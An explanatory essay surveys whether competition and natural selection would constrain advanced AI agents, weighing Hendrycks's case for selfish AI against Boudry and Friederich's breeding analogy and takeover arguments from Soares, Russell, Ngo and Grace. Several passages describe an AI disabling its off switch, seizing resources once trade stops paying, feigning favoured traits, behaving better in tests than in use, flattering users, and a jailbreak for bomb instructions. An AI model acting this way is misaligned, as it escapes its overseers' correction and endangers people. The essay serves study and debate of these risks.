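# Whether competition and natural selection would constrain advanced AI agents

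## What would it mean for competition to constrain an AI agent?

An AI agent is software that acts in pursuit of a goal without a person directing each step. Current agents typically combine a large trained model with tools for writing code, searching the web or sending messages. If such agents become much more capable than people, something will still determine which of them exist, how many copies each one has and what they can do without penalty. Biologists and economists have long studied how competition determines these things for organisms and firms, and AI researchers disagree about how much of that reasoning applies to AI agents.

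On one view, the most capable agent, or a handful of them, will shape the future to match what they want. People who hold this view point to how thoroughly human planning has reshaped the planet. On the opposing view, the agents that last and multiply will be those whose conduct suits their environment, whatever they want, and the result may be something no agent aimed at. Both views can describe the same event, as when a company chooses its product and the market determines which companies survive. The views conflict when a very capable agent wants something that competition would punish. What happens then depends largely on whether one agent becomes so much more capable than the others that they no longer affect the outcome.

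Three other terms recur in this debate. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a mathematical model from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Lo and Zhao (2026) use the word more narrowly, to mean helping humans in ways that reduce the system's own copying. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share intermediate aims, such as survival and resources, because those help with almost any goal. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent challenges to itself. A singleton might have no competitors, and so might end selection.

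### Natural selection among AI models

Natural selection is change in a population because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced it to three conditions: individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in that respect. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, although he offers two reformulations of it.

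Suppose a thousand businesses adapt the same AI model to their own needs. Some versions check with a person before spending money and others don't, which gives variation. Businesses run more copies of the versions that finish more work per dollar, which is differential reproduction. Next year's versions start from the weights, data or training methods of this year's popular ones, which is heredity. If the versions that skip the check finish more work per dollar, their share will grow, even if every business would have preferred a careful agent.

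Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thinks AI development will easily meet all three conditions. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he expects agents to differ in their goals, world models and planning ability. He argues that heredity requires only that new systems resemble old ones, which can happen through imitation or when developers reuse a dataset to train a model from scratch. The conditions do seem easy to meet, but web browsers also meet them (his own example), so meeting them establishes little about how strong the selection is or which traits will spread.

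The answer depends on fitness and selection pressure. Fitness here means the expected number of copies a variant leaves, relative to its competitors. Genetics textbooks often begin with an absolute version. LibreTexts' *One Locus Models of Selection*, for example, defines fitness as the expected number of offspring of an individual with a given genotype. A selection pressure is any feature of the environment that makes some variants leave more copies than others.

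Neither idea requires conflict or scarcity. In Lewontin's example, two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the population rises, though it takes nothing from the other. Selection among AI systems would therefore continue even if chips and electricity were abundant, as long as some systems multiplied faster than others.

Lewontin also describes experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group on RNA molecules that replicate in a test tube. In the presence of a chemical that inhibits replication, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present, and that advantage did not require the molecules to be aware of it.

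### How quickly an advantage spreads

Let s be a variant's growth advantage, the amount by which its logarithmic growth rate per generation exceeds that of the rest of the population. An s of 0.1 means roughly 10% more copies per generation. If the variant makes up a share p of the population, its odds are p/(1 − p), and each generation multiplies those odds by e^s.

At 1% of the population the odds are 1 to 99, and at 99% they are 99 to 1. Getting from one to the other requires the odds to rise by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. The time this takes is

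t = ln(9,801) / s ≈ 9.2 / s generations.

In Spiegelman's molecules, the resistant mutant's advantage is about 0.18 per minute, so it would go from 1% to 99% of the population in about 52 minutes if growth continued unchecked. For AI systems, the time depends on what counts as a generation. Lo and Zhao use one cycle of training and deployment, which they put at three months to a year.

| Growth advantage s | Generations from 1% to 99% | At three months each | At one year each |
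|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 920 | about 230 years | about 920 years |
| 0.1 | about 92 | about 23 years | about 92 years |
| 1 | about 9 | a little over 2 years | about 9 years |

Being rarer at the start delays a variant's spread less than one might expect, because the formula uses only the logarithm of the starting odds. A variant that begins at one in a million needs about 18.4/s generations, twice as many as one that begins at one in a hundred. The size of the advantage matters far more. Luck also matters. In Lo and Zhao's model, shocks hit whole populations at once, and over short periods they can outweigh a small difference in growth. In their simulations of what follows when human control over copying ends, the population took a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations to come close to the mix of behaviour that selection favours. The parameters are illustrative, but the formula also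 predicts slow change when the advantages are small.

Hendrycks expects something much faster. He imagines future AI systems rewriting their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so that millions of generations could pass within a human lifetime. This is speculation about systems that do not yet exist, and the count of generations is also doubtful, because a rewrite counts as a generation only if something makes some versions leave more copies than others before the next rewrite. If selection depends on quarterly sales or customers' decisions to renew, faster rewriting does not speed it up. It might if agents copy themselves and compete directly for computing time.

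At today's pace, selection could replace most of a population within a decade only if the advantage were very large. Being much better at the job might give an agent that large an advantage, but a slight tendency towards selfishness probably would not.

### Removal, copying and foresight

Competition can eliminate an agent whose behavior hurts its chances of survival, and it can change which variants leave copies. Neither effect requires the agent to understand anything. Competition can also give an agent that foresees these outcomes a reason to adjust before they happen.

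The economist Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that much of economic theory survives without the common assumption that businesses maximise profits, which critics had attacked on the grounds that no business knows enough to do so. He imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has any petrol stations. Before long, the only people still moving are on that road. They got there by luck, though an observer might call them wise. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic moves too, although no traveller has changed route. Firms that make profits likewise survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were thinking, so Alchian wrote that individual motivation and foresight, "while sufficient, are not necessary".

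An AI agent that costs more to run than it earns could disappear in the same way, without understanding why. But removal alone only eliminates some of what already exists. The travellers leave no descendants, so nothing accumulates from one journey to the next. Accumulation requires copying, which Alchian found among firms. They imitate whatever successful firms appear to have in common, and sometimes innovate by copying badly.

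Imitation is an unreliable form of heredity because a firm often cannot tell which of its rival's habits produced the rival's success. AI developers have less of this difficulty because they can copy a model's weights exactly, including both useful and harmful traits, without knowing which traits made the model profitable. In this respect, Alchian's argument may apply better to AI models than to the firms he wrote about.

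It also explains how selfish behaviour could spread without selfish intent. In this debate, "selfish" describes any behaviour that promotes an agent's own survival or copying at the expense of others. Hendrycks gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The fluke reaches its next host this way without planning to.

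Two of Alchian's qualifications matter for AI. First, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, so if they are all inefficient, a slightly less inefficient firm will survive. An agent with no close rival can therefore survive despite wasting a good deal of its resources or spending them on goals that do nothing for its growth. Second, survival is weak evidence of merit. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops once the players are level again. After ten years of eight-hour days, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, by chance alone. Similarly, if an AI system with some striking trait lasts a long time, we can't conclude that the trait is the reason.

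Foresight changes how a population adapts. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion to their other paper, compares populations facing a sudden change in their environment. If behaviours are fixed and only the share of each variant changes, the population has to wait for the well-adapted variant to spread. The model leaves out mutation, so selection can't supply that variant if nobody has it at the start. If individuals can learn and pass on what they learned, the delay no longer grows without limit as the well-adapted variant gets rarer. A lineage that closes a tenth of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the well-adapted behaviour each generation will have closed 99% of it after 44 generations, even if no member behaved well to begin with. An agent that also generates several variants of itself and keeps the best one adapts even faster.

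But in the same model, more searching also brings the agent to the wrong behaviour sooner if the evaluator that picks the best variant has the wrong target. Foresight of this kind constrains an agent only to the extent that it understands the competition accurately. Unlike a bacterium in a lab culture, an agent that understands the pressure on it may also try to change that pressure. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that more capable systems might influence the institutions that evaluate them, but they leave this possibility largely outside their model.

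### Limits on actions and limits on goals

The claim that competition constrains an agent can mean that competition limits what the agent can do or that it limits which goals can persist, and these two meanings are easy to confuse.

An AI agent might aim to cover a country in data centres. Rivals could stop it by owning the land, outbidding it for electricity or reporting it to the authorities. The agent would keep its goal, though, and would try again if the rivals weakened. This kind of limit works immediately and needs no copying or heredity.

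In a large population of agents, some may spend part of their income on a project that does nothing for their own growth. Even if nobody blocks them, they leave fewer copies each generation than the others, until hardly any agent with that project remains. This takes roughly the time shown in the table, and it requires that agents pass their goals on to their copies.

Evidence for one kind of limit is therefore not evidence for the other. Instrumental convergence further weakens the link between the two, because selection acts on what agents do. If two agents with quite different final goals both conclude that they should survive and gather resources for now, they behave alike and leave the same number of copies. Neither has a growth advantage, so competition of any intensity would leave both goals in place.

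A constraint on AI also doesn't have to favour humans. Hendrycks expects competition to reward agents with weaker scruples, since an agent willing to break a rule when nobody will catch it has more options than one that never will. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that people select AI systems for being useful and so are likely to produce a submissive flatterer with no urge to dominate. The disagreement is partly about who does the selecting. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), humans will at least initially decide which systems receive computing resources, and hence which lineages (chains of systems, each derived from an earlier one) grow. People can therefore influence selection for now, but they may not use that influence well, since, as Hendrycks notes, a system that only appears useful can also win adoption.

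Under the growth formula, competition could work against people. Suppose, as in one of the cases Lo and Zhao analyse, that helping humans uses 5% of the resources an AI system would otherwise put into copying itself, and that humans treat helpful and unhelpful systems alike. When shocks are rare, the ratio of helpful to unhelpful systems falls by about 5% every cycle. Helpful systems would shrink from 99% of the population to 1% in roughly 180 cycles, or between 45 and 180 years. In the model, humans can reverse the trend by directing enough of their support to the helpful systems, provided they can identify them and the systems still need the support.

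## Would a more capable AI take over the human role in shaping the planet?

The argument that a very capable agent would decide the future, whatever its environment rewards, rests largely on a comparison with humans. Humans are not the strongest or fastest animals, yet the fate of most large animals now depends heavily on what people do. If AI systems surpassed humans as much as humans surpass gorillas, the fate of humans might depend on AI in the same way.

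### The argument and its sources

In *Four Background Claims* (2015), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argues that humans came to dominate other species because they have a general ability to solve problems. They used this ability to fill their surroundings with refrigerators, cars and cities. Soares argues that AI systems could come to have much more of it, and so could end up with much more control over the future than humans have.

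Soares also answers the objection that the world is too competitive for any machine to beat humanity as a whole, so AI systems would have to work with people and join their economy. He agrees that they would at first. An AI built to collect stamps, for example, would begin by earning money to buy them. But a selfish agent has a reason to trade only while trading brings it more than taking would, and an agent with a large enough technological or strategic advantage would get more by taking. In his extreme example, the stamp collector invents nanomachines that turn all the matter they can reach, including people, into stamps.

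Soares calls the claim that an AI could gain such an advantage the least certain of those he lists, but he still expects it to be true. His reasons are that technologically superior groups have often dominated their rivals, many possible technologies remain undeveloped, and software could coordinate faster than people do. He adds that the advantage might go to the AI's operators, in which case some people would still be in charge.

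In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy once they share the world with much more intelligent machines. He calls this the gorilla problem. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what humans allow. Russell thinks humans can avoid ending up in the gorillas' position if they design the machines differently.

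Richard Ngo's second species argument, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), says more about what would have to go wrong. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with cognitive skills that carry over to many kinds of task. Ngo fears that humans could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Taken together, the three versions give an argument with five premises:

1. Humans largely determine what happens to other species.
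2. They can do this because of their superior cognitive abilities.
3. AI systems will surpass humans in those abilities.
4. Some of these systems will pursue large, long-term goals that conflict with what people want.
5. Rivals, dependence on people and other obstacles will not stop those systems from gaining control.

If all five hold, humanity's future will depend on what AI systems do. Ngo is most confident that AI will become much more intelligent than people and least confident that it will pursue long-term, large-scale goals. He says that whether AI gains control depends on how fast it develops, how transparent it is, how tightly people constrain it and how well they cooperate.

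The argument often appears in a shorter form. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) infers human loss of control directly from superior cognitive abilities, without mentioning goals or obstacles. In a passage quoted there, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith likes the short form as an intuition but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

### The evidence of human dominance

Boudry and Friederich write in *The Selfish Machine?* that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of living mammals, which leaves less than 4% for all wild mammals, from mice to whales.

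The comparison with the past is less certain. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* discusses a widely cited estimate by the biologist Yinon Bar-On and colleagues. They put the large land mammals alive before the extinctions of the last ice age at about 0.04 billion tonnes of carbon, and today's total, including humans and livestock, at about 0.17 billion. By those figures, the total has grown more than fourfold, even though the wild part has shrunk. But they warn that the older figure is very hard to estimate. If it were twice as high, the total would have only about doubled. The 96% share doesn't depend on the older figure because it describes the present.

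Another way to measure human dominance is to multiply the mass of animals by how far they travel. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* uses this measure, and its title states the result. Its estimates could be off by a factor of about three for wild land animals and about 1.3 for humans and their vehicles.

All of these figures measure presence better than control. Bacteria far outweigh humans, and cattle are extremely successful if judged only by mass. The livestock figures support the argument because people decide where cattle live, when they breed and when they die. Livestock production also takes up more than a quarter of the world's land, as *Livestock–wildlife interactions* reports, so people's decisions about cattle affect many wild animals too.

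Extinctions may show human influence much further back. Over roughly the last 50,000 years, mammoths, giant ground sloths, Australia's giant marsupials and many other large animals died out. The main evidence that people were responsible is the timing. The losses came at different dates on different continents, often within some thousands of years of people's arrival, and many of the animals had survived earlier swings in climate. Researchers still dispute how much a changing climate contributed, especially in North America, where people were spreading as the last ice age ended. The human role is clearer on islands. New Zealand's moa, a group of flightless birds, disappeared within a couple of centuries of Polynesian settlement, with no comparable change in climate.

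Elephants and gorillas now depend on human decisions about land and hunting, so the premise about human dominance does not require people to have killed the mammoths. If people did cause the early extinctions, then small groups with simple weapons transformed whole continents, almost certainly without meaning to.

### How much of this did people choose?

Soares writes that people shape their environments "to their will". That describes refrigerators and cities fairly well, but much of what humans have done to the planet was a side effect. People warmed the atmosphere by burning coal for energy, and bred resistant bacteria by taking antibiotics to treat infections. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* attributes the global decline in biodiversity mainly to changes in land use and other human impacts. A farmer who clears a forest usually wants a field, and the harm to the species living there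 is incidental.

Deliberate killing can also have results that nobody wanted. *A response to the Richards et al*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a version of the argument in which humans nearly drove rhinos extinct without any malice, partly by hunting them for their horns. Each hunter meant to kill a rhino, but extinction would have ended the supply of horns.

Rivalry between groups explains much of the rest. If a fishing crew leaves fish in the sea, another crew may catch them, so every crew has a reason to fish hard even when they would all prefer a larger stock. Governments face a similar problem when a rival builds more weapons, as do companies when a competitor cuts costs. People make each of these decisions, but humanity as a whole does not choose their combined effect.

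Humans are the most capable species, but the present doesn't match what they want. Human history is therefore poor evidence that the future will match what the most capable species wants. It is still good evidence that the fate of other species depends on what the most capable one does, even when the effects are unintended. For example, gorillas lose their habitat when people turn a forest into a plantation, whether or not those people thought about gorillas.

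Russell's imagined disasters follow the same pattern. In one, people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification. It finds a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. People suffocate, although the machine has no goal that concerns them.

Drug resistance shows that a species can dominate the planet without controlling what evolves on it. Every antibiotic selects for bacteria that can survive it. People understand this process well and can slow it, but they haven't been able to stop it. A dominant AI might have similar trouble controlling the evolution of anything that reproduces around it, including other AI systems.

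A more capable AI might also have less trouble shaping the planet than people do, if Soares is right that software can coordinate much better. A single system with one plan could avoid the wasteful contests among billions of people with separate aims. Human history offers little evidence about how such a system would behave, because humanity has never acted as one agent.

### Individual minds and accumulated culture

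Writers on both sides of the debate attribute human dominance to intelligence. In a research agenda quoted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, Soares and his colleague Benja Fallenstein say that what let humanity shape the world was "not strength, not speed, but intelligence". Boudry and Friederich, who are sceptical of some arguments for AI takeover, largely agree but stress collective intelligence.

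In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes almost entirely from what earlier generations discovered and passed on, and from banks, messaging and other systems that let huge numbers of people work together, rather than from his own mind.

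Recent history fits her account. The world's population grew from about 600 million in 1700 to more than 8 billion in 2023, and human power over the environment grew greatly. There is no reason to think individual brains improved much in that time. The increase in power came from more people, more accumulated knowledge and better ways of organising both.

If human power comes from culture and numbers, an AI somewhat smarter than one person would not gain humanity's position through intelligence alone. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann's help. Adding an AI a little better than von Neumann shouldn't cut such a project from years to hours. The AI might make a large difference to one research project and still have far less power than a whole society.

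The reply is that an AI would not start where Alice did, because it can read much of what people have written, and a developer who has trained one system can run many copies of it. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at using humanity's accumulated knowledge and at coordinating, which might put them in an even stronger position than the simple story about intelligence suggests. She is less sure that they would learn everything people pick up from working together, or from owning a factory whose design contains knowledge nobody wrote down.

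Because of the culture objection, the relevant comparison is between all AI systems working together and all of humanity, including the tools people use. Grace thinks AI systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million 21st-century civilisations probably could. People's tools will also improve. An AI system that makes art would be much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in 2022 who had AI tools.

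In her account, what a person gets from society also depends on whether others will employ, pay and listen to them, and on what the law lets them own. People could withhold these advantages from an AI system, so it might have none of them. If people buy its work and its owner keeps the money, the system can do a great deal for the economy without gaining much power of its own. Withholding these advantages would limit the system less if it could persuade people to act for it or obtain hardware illegally, as Soares thinks it might.

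### How much is greater intelligence worth?

Grace also doubts that intelligence outweighs other advantages as reliably as the argument assumes. Elephants are much smarter than gnats, but they don't rule gnats or obviously control their surroundings any better than gnats do. By the very rough figures she cites, someone with an IQ of 130 earns $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. That is useful, but money, allies and social standing can easily matter more.

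The elephant comparison shows that intelligence doesn't always lead to dominance, but it is weak evidence about the argument's central case. Elephants have no cumulative technology, and they rarely need what gnats need. Humans and gorillas do compete for the same land, and humans usually win. The point about income has a similar weakness, since people differ from one another far less than a very advanced AI might differ from them.

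Grace anticipates this reply, and thinks the range of human ability is often wide. In chess, the gap between the best and worst players is about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale, while the gap between amateurs and random play may be from 400 to 2,800. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997. If progress elsewhere were similar, people would have decades to adapt between the first competent systems and the first superhuman ones. But AI has crossed the human range much faster in some other fields, so chess is weak evidence about future progress.

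No human can now beat the best chess programs, but this gives the programs no power over anything else. AI Impacts makes the same point about calculators, which are better at sums than any person. The relevant abilities are probably those that people use to gain and keep power, such as planning, persuasion and developing technology. The short version of the argument leaves out how much better an AI would have to be at each of them.

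AI may also have little room to improve on people in some activities. Nobody can do better than perfect play at noughts and crosses, and chaos limits how far ahead even an excellent forecaster can predict the weather. Grace expects more room for improvement where speed matters, where people use inefficient methods, and in contests where success depends on being better than an opponent. A struggle for control would be such a contest, so an AI would only need to predict people better than they predicted it, even if it couldn't predict everything they did.

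Corporations provide another test of how far capability leads to control. Large companies can do far more than any individual, and their goals only partly match the public's. Grace argues that the usual case for AI takeover, with small changes, would imply that companies should already have taken control from people, which they haven't. One explanation is that companies consist of people, who can refuse orders, leave or report a crime, and that many companies compete under the same laws. An AI workforce would remove the first of these limits, but the example of corporations gives some reason to think that competition and law might still work.

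### Capability and the motive to dominate

People design AI systems, train them and supply their chips and electricity, whereas gorillas had no say in what humans would become. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this undermines the comparison between humans facing AI and gorillas facing humans. In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, he argues that humans and gorillas both come from natural selection, which tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. Intelligence alone doesn't supply such motives. Two equally intelligent systems could have completely different aims, or one of them could have no aims and do nothing.

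Ngo accepts much of this. He says human success also depended on a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", and that intelligence would have achieved nothing without it. He also worries that his claims about AI goals may rely too much on human psychology.

Russell replies that an AI doesn't need an evolved drive to resist being switched off. If a machine has the fixed objective of fetching coffee and is intelligent enough, it will understand that it can't fetch the coffee when it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable the switch. This is a case of instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on how the machine came to exist. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection by humans could produce docile AI, but they don't rebut the argument from instrumental convergence, which they recognise as separate and leave outside the scope of their paper.

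Instrumental convergence doesn't show that most agents would try to take control. Grace says that she wants some good romance, and that ruling the universe would help a little, but that it would take so much effort and so many resources that the idea is absurd. An AI told to increase Amazon's market share might likewise find that selling things works better than killing everyone. Taking over may be much easier for an AI than for a person, but someone has to show that it would be easy enough to be worth doing.

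Designers can also influence how an AI behaves, whereas gorillas never had this kind of influence over humans. Russell proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn this from people's behaviour. Such a machine would have a positive incentive to let people switch it off, according to the Cato Institute's review of *Human Compatible*. This approach helps only if developers know how to build such a machine and choose to do so, and the same review notes that competition can push companies to cut corners on safety.

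Grace's point about costs fits well with what Soares says about trade. Let T be what an agent gains by dealing with others peacefully, S the value of what it could seize, and C the cost of seizing it, including the risk of failure. A selfish agent has a reason to remain peaceful as long as

T > S − C.

In Grace's example, C is enormous. Rivals raise C if they would resist or retaliate. Depending on people also raises C, because an agent that harms its suppliers may lose what they supply. Greater capability tends to lower C, and also lowers T if the agent can make what it used to buy. An agent that cares about people for their own sake would also count harm to them as a loss, so it might stay peaceful even when it could win.

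The argument supports only a conditional claim. If AI systems together became far more capable than people with all their tools, and if some of those systems pursued large aims that people didn't share, human lives would depend mainly on what AI systems did, whether or not they meant any harm. The comparison with gorillas does not show how large C would be for AI systems, because people supply AI systems with electricity, decide which ones have successors, and compete in groups to build them first, while gorillas had no such role in human evolution.

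## Is competition between AI companies a form of natural selection?

Managers, customers and officials decide which AI systems have successors, but they have rivals of their own. A company that would prefer to release a cautious model may release a less cautious one because a competitor is about to. Such competition meets Lewontin's three conditions, so it is natural selection in the broad sense. It is harder to say what it will favour. Hendrycks thinks it will favour selfish AI systems, for much the same reasons that evolution has produced so many selfish animals. Boudry and Friederich think AI companies are more like dog breeders, who can select for obedience.

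### How competition could favour selfish AI

Web browsers also meet Lewontin's conditions, so Hendrycks needs a further argument to show that AI is dangerous. He argues that competition weakens safety measures, citing the history of the field as evidence. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, from the 2010s, learned chess by playing against itself and could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its reasoning was much harder to follow. Developers of large language models even discovered some of their models' abilities only after release. Within days of ChatGPT's launch, users got it to explain how to build a bomb, despite its developers' efforts to prevent this.

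This history shows that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence about safety measures in general, because nobody knew how to get comparable performance from transparent programs. It also doesn't show that AI systems have become more selfish.

Hendrycks relies on examples of how selfishness might help an AI system survive or spread. If a company has to drop one of two systems, it will probably drop the one that is easy to switch off and keep the one so involved in daily work that removing it would be disruptive. The system it keeps survives without having any wish to survive. People may also keep a system that pleads with them not to turn it off, or one that imitates a dead relative, whether or not it feels anything. And an agent that gains money and influence can do more for its owner, which encourages others to adopt agents like it.

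He also counts much milder behaviour as selfish, such as an AI system automating a task and leaving people jobless, even if the system has no concept of humans. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also counts AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors. With a definition this broad, competition will almost certainly favour some selfish behaviour. But a program that replaces clerks need not deceive anyone or resist shutdown, so its spread is little evidence that the dangerous kinds of selfishness will spread.

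Natural selection can also produce cooperation. Vampire bats, for example, share blood with members of their group that have failed to feed. Hendrycks's last step is to argue that the mechanisms behind such behaviour would not make AI systems cooperate with people. For two of these mechanisms, biologists have simple formulas. Natural selection favours helping a relative if

rB > C,

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative and r is how closely the two are related. (Hendrycks's paper has this inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.) Humans and AI systems are not related at all in this sense, so r is zero and no benefit is large enough.

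An animal can also gain by helping an unrelated partner who may return the favour. Roughly, this requires

wB > C,

where w is the probability that the two will meet again and B is now the value of the returned favour. Hendrycks accepts that AI systems might cooperate with people on this basis for as long as people have something to offer. Once AI systems are far more capable, he expects B to be close to zero. People rarely cooperate with ravens, for much the same reason.

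Competition between groups might make things worse. Chimpanzees cooperate within their own troop and attack others, and AI systems might treat humans as another troop. Hendrycks doesn't want to rely on AI systems reasoning their way to morality either. That would work only if reasoning can uncover moral truths, those truths are good for humans in practice, and AI systems act on them. For instance, an AI convinced of utilitarianism might decide that it could create more pleasure by replacing people.

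These points about cooperation matter much less while people choose which AI systems to copy. A sheepdog herds sheep because its ancestors were cooperative enough for people to breed from them, so we don't need kinship or reciprocity to explain its behavior.

### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and Friederich build their reply on a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Populations that meet Lewontin's conditions can do so to different degrees, so Godfrey-Smith imagines a "Darwinian space" with a dimension for each important way in which evolving populations differ. Wild animals are a paradigm case, because many small inherited differences gradually build up complex adaptations. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because they copy themselves without mutating, which leaves almost no variation for selection to act on.

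The table shows where wild animals, dogs and commercial AI models fall on the main dimensions. Boudry and Friederich discuss many of these placements, and the others follow from how breeders and AI companies work.

| Dimension | Wild animals | Dogs | Commercial AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | Very high, with rare mutations | Very high, with rare mutations | Nearly perfect for copies of one model, much lower between versions |
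| Typical size of inherited changes | Small | Small, though breeders choose the crosses | Often large, including complete redesigns |
| Smoothness of the fitness landscape (whether small changes have small effects on fitness) | Fairly smooth | Fairly smooth | Unclear |
| Separation of reproductive cells from the rest of the body | Clear | Clear | No close equivalent |
| Dependence of success on the individual's own traits | High | High, as breeders judge them | Partial, since price and distribution also matter |
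| Sources of inherited traits | Parents | Parents | Earlier models, rivals' methods and shared data |
| Who or what selects | The environment | Mainly breeders | Developers, buyers and regulators |

Commercial AI models differ from wild animals in nearly every way, while dogs differ from them mainly in that people choose which dogs breed. Not all of the differences between AI models and wild animals are reassuring.

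Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when developers borrow freely from one another, because their systems' lineages mix. But borrowing can also make a trait spread faster. Bacteria pass resistance genes to unrelated bacteria, which is one reason antibiotic resistance spreads so quickly. If one company finds a technique that makes its models more profitable but harder to monitor, its rivals can copy it long before that company has taken over the market.

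Selection works faster when a model's success depends more on its own traits. Hendrycks notes that Internet Explorer had an advantage because Microsoft made it necessary for certain websites and prevented users from removing it. An AI model could likewise spread because its owner also sells a popular phone or office program. When a model's behaviour has less effect on its sales, any particular behaviour gives a smaller growth advantage, and selection takes longer to spread it.

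### Breeding for obedience

For Boudry and Friederich, the most important dimension is who selects. Evolution is domesticated if humans choose which individuals reproduce. By this standard, AI models are still domesticated, because a company decides whether to release a new model even if its predecessor wrote much of the code.

Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks changes what he means by "natural selection" partway through. To show that AI systems evolve, he uses a definition that also covers dogs. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions, since they differ in temperament, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Hendrycks's conclusion that AI systems will become selfish follows only if nobody is choosing which systems spread.

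In his appendix, Hendrycks explains why he ignores the distinction between natural selection and selection by people. He says that people who formally control AI often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive. If a manager must buy the most profitable agent or lose the contract to a rival, it hardly matters that a person made the choice. And if breeding agents to be unselfish makes them less competitive, someone else will breed selfish ones.

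The breeder comparison therefore works only if the breeders have enough freedom to act on their preferences and notice the traits that matter. Darwin distinguished breeders who pursue a definite goal from people who change a breed unintentionally by favouring the animals they like. Users often influence AI models in this unintentional way. If many users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, a developer who trains a model on those ratings may get a model that flatters people, even though the users weren't trying to create one.

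A capable agent might also work out which traits people are selecting for and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent would do this only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to be the cause, models would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They see no compelling reason to expect that.

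This reply is only partly convincing, because a model can behave better in tests than in ordinary use without any plan to deceive. Its training may have rewarded good behaviour in situations that resemble tests. If developers release the models with the best test results, they will favour models that behave this way, even if no earlier model was selfish in Boudry and Friederich's sense.

Boudry and Friederich also respond to the worry that nobody fully understands how AI models work. People can select for a trait without understanding its mechanism, as breeders did before they knew about DNA. Even now, plant breeders sometimes irradiate seeds and see what grows. But Boudry and Friederich also mention that potato breeders often ended up with poisonous potatoes. A breeder can discard a potato once someone finds out it is poisonous, but people might not discover a comparable flaw in an AI model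 until millions have started using it.

### When does safety pay?

Air travel became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Boudry and Friederich's explanation is that passengers and regulators selected for safety. Airlines that neglect it risk their reputation and possibly their existence. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power is a similar case. Critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety, but nuclear energy now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as loss of coolant, whereas Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has far more uses and therefore far more ways to go wrong.

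In Human Progress, Boudry applies the same reasoning to chatbots. He expects a company to react frantically when its chatbot encourages suicide or urges a user to leave their spouse. In these cases, the harm is easy to see and trace to the product.

A formal model can help answer whether competition rewards or punishes safety, and the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks didn't have one. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* on Marginal Revolution, Cowen asked what justified Hendrycks's estimate of more than an 80% chance of doom when the paper contained only verbal arguments. He wanted a model that included simple facts, such as that people copy and recommend AI systems that please them, as when users preferred GPT-4 to its predecessor. He doubted that most people want ruthless assistants.

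People can also give AI systems incentives through contracts, as they do with employees. In the standard economic theory, an employer who can't observe a worker's effort can get the best possible result if the worker doesn't mind risk. For example, the worker can pay the employer a fixed fee and keep everything else the work earns, so the worker bears the full loss from any slacking. A worker who dislikes risk will want a safer contract and will then work less hard, though usually still a fair amount. This theory is a useful benchmark, but it assumes that the AI system wants what the contract pays and can't take it without doing the work.

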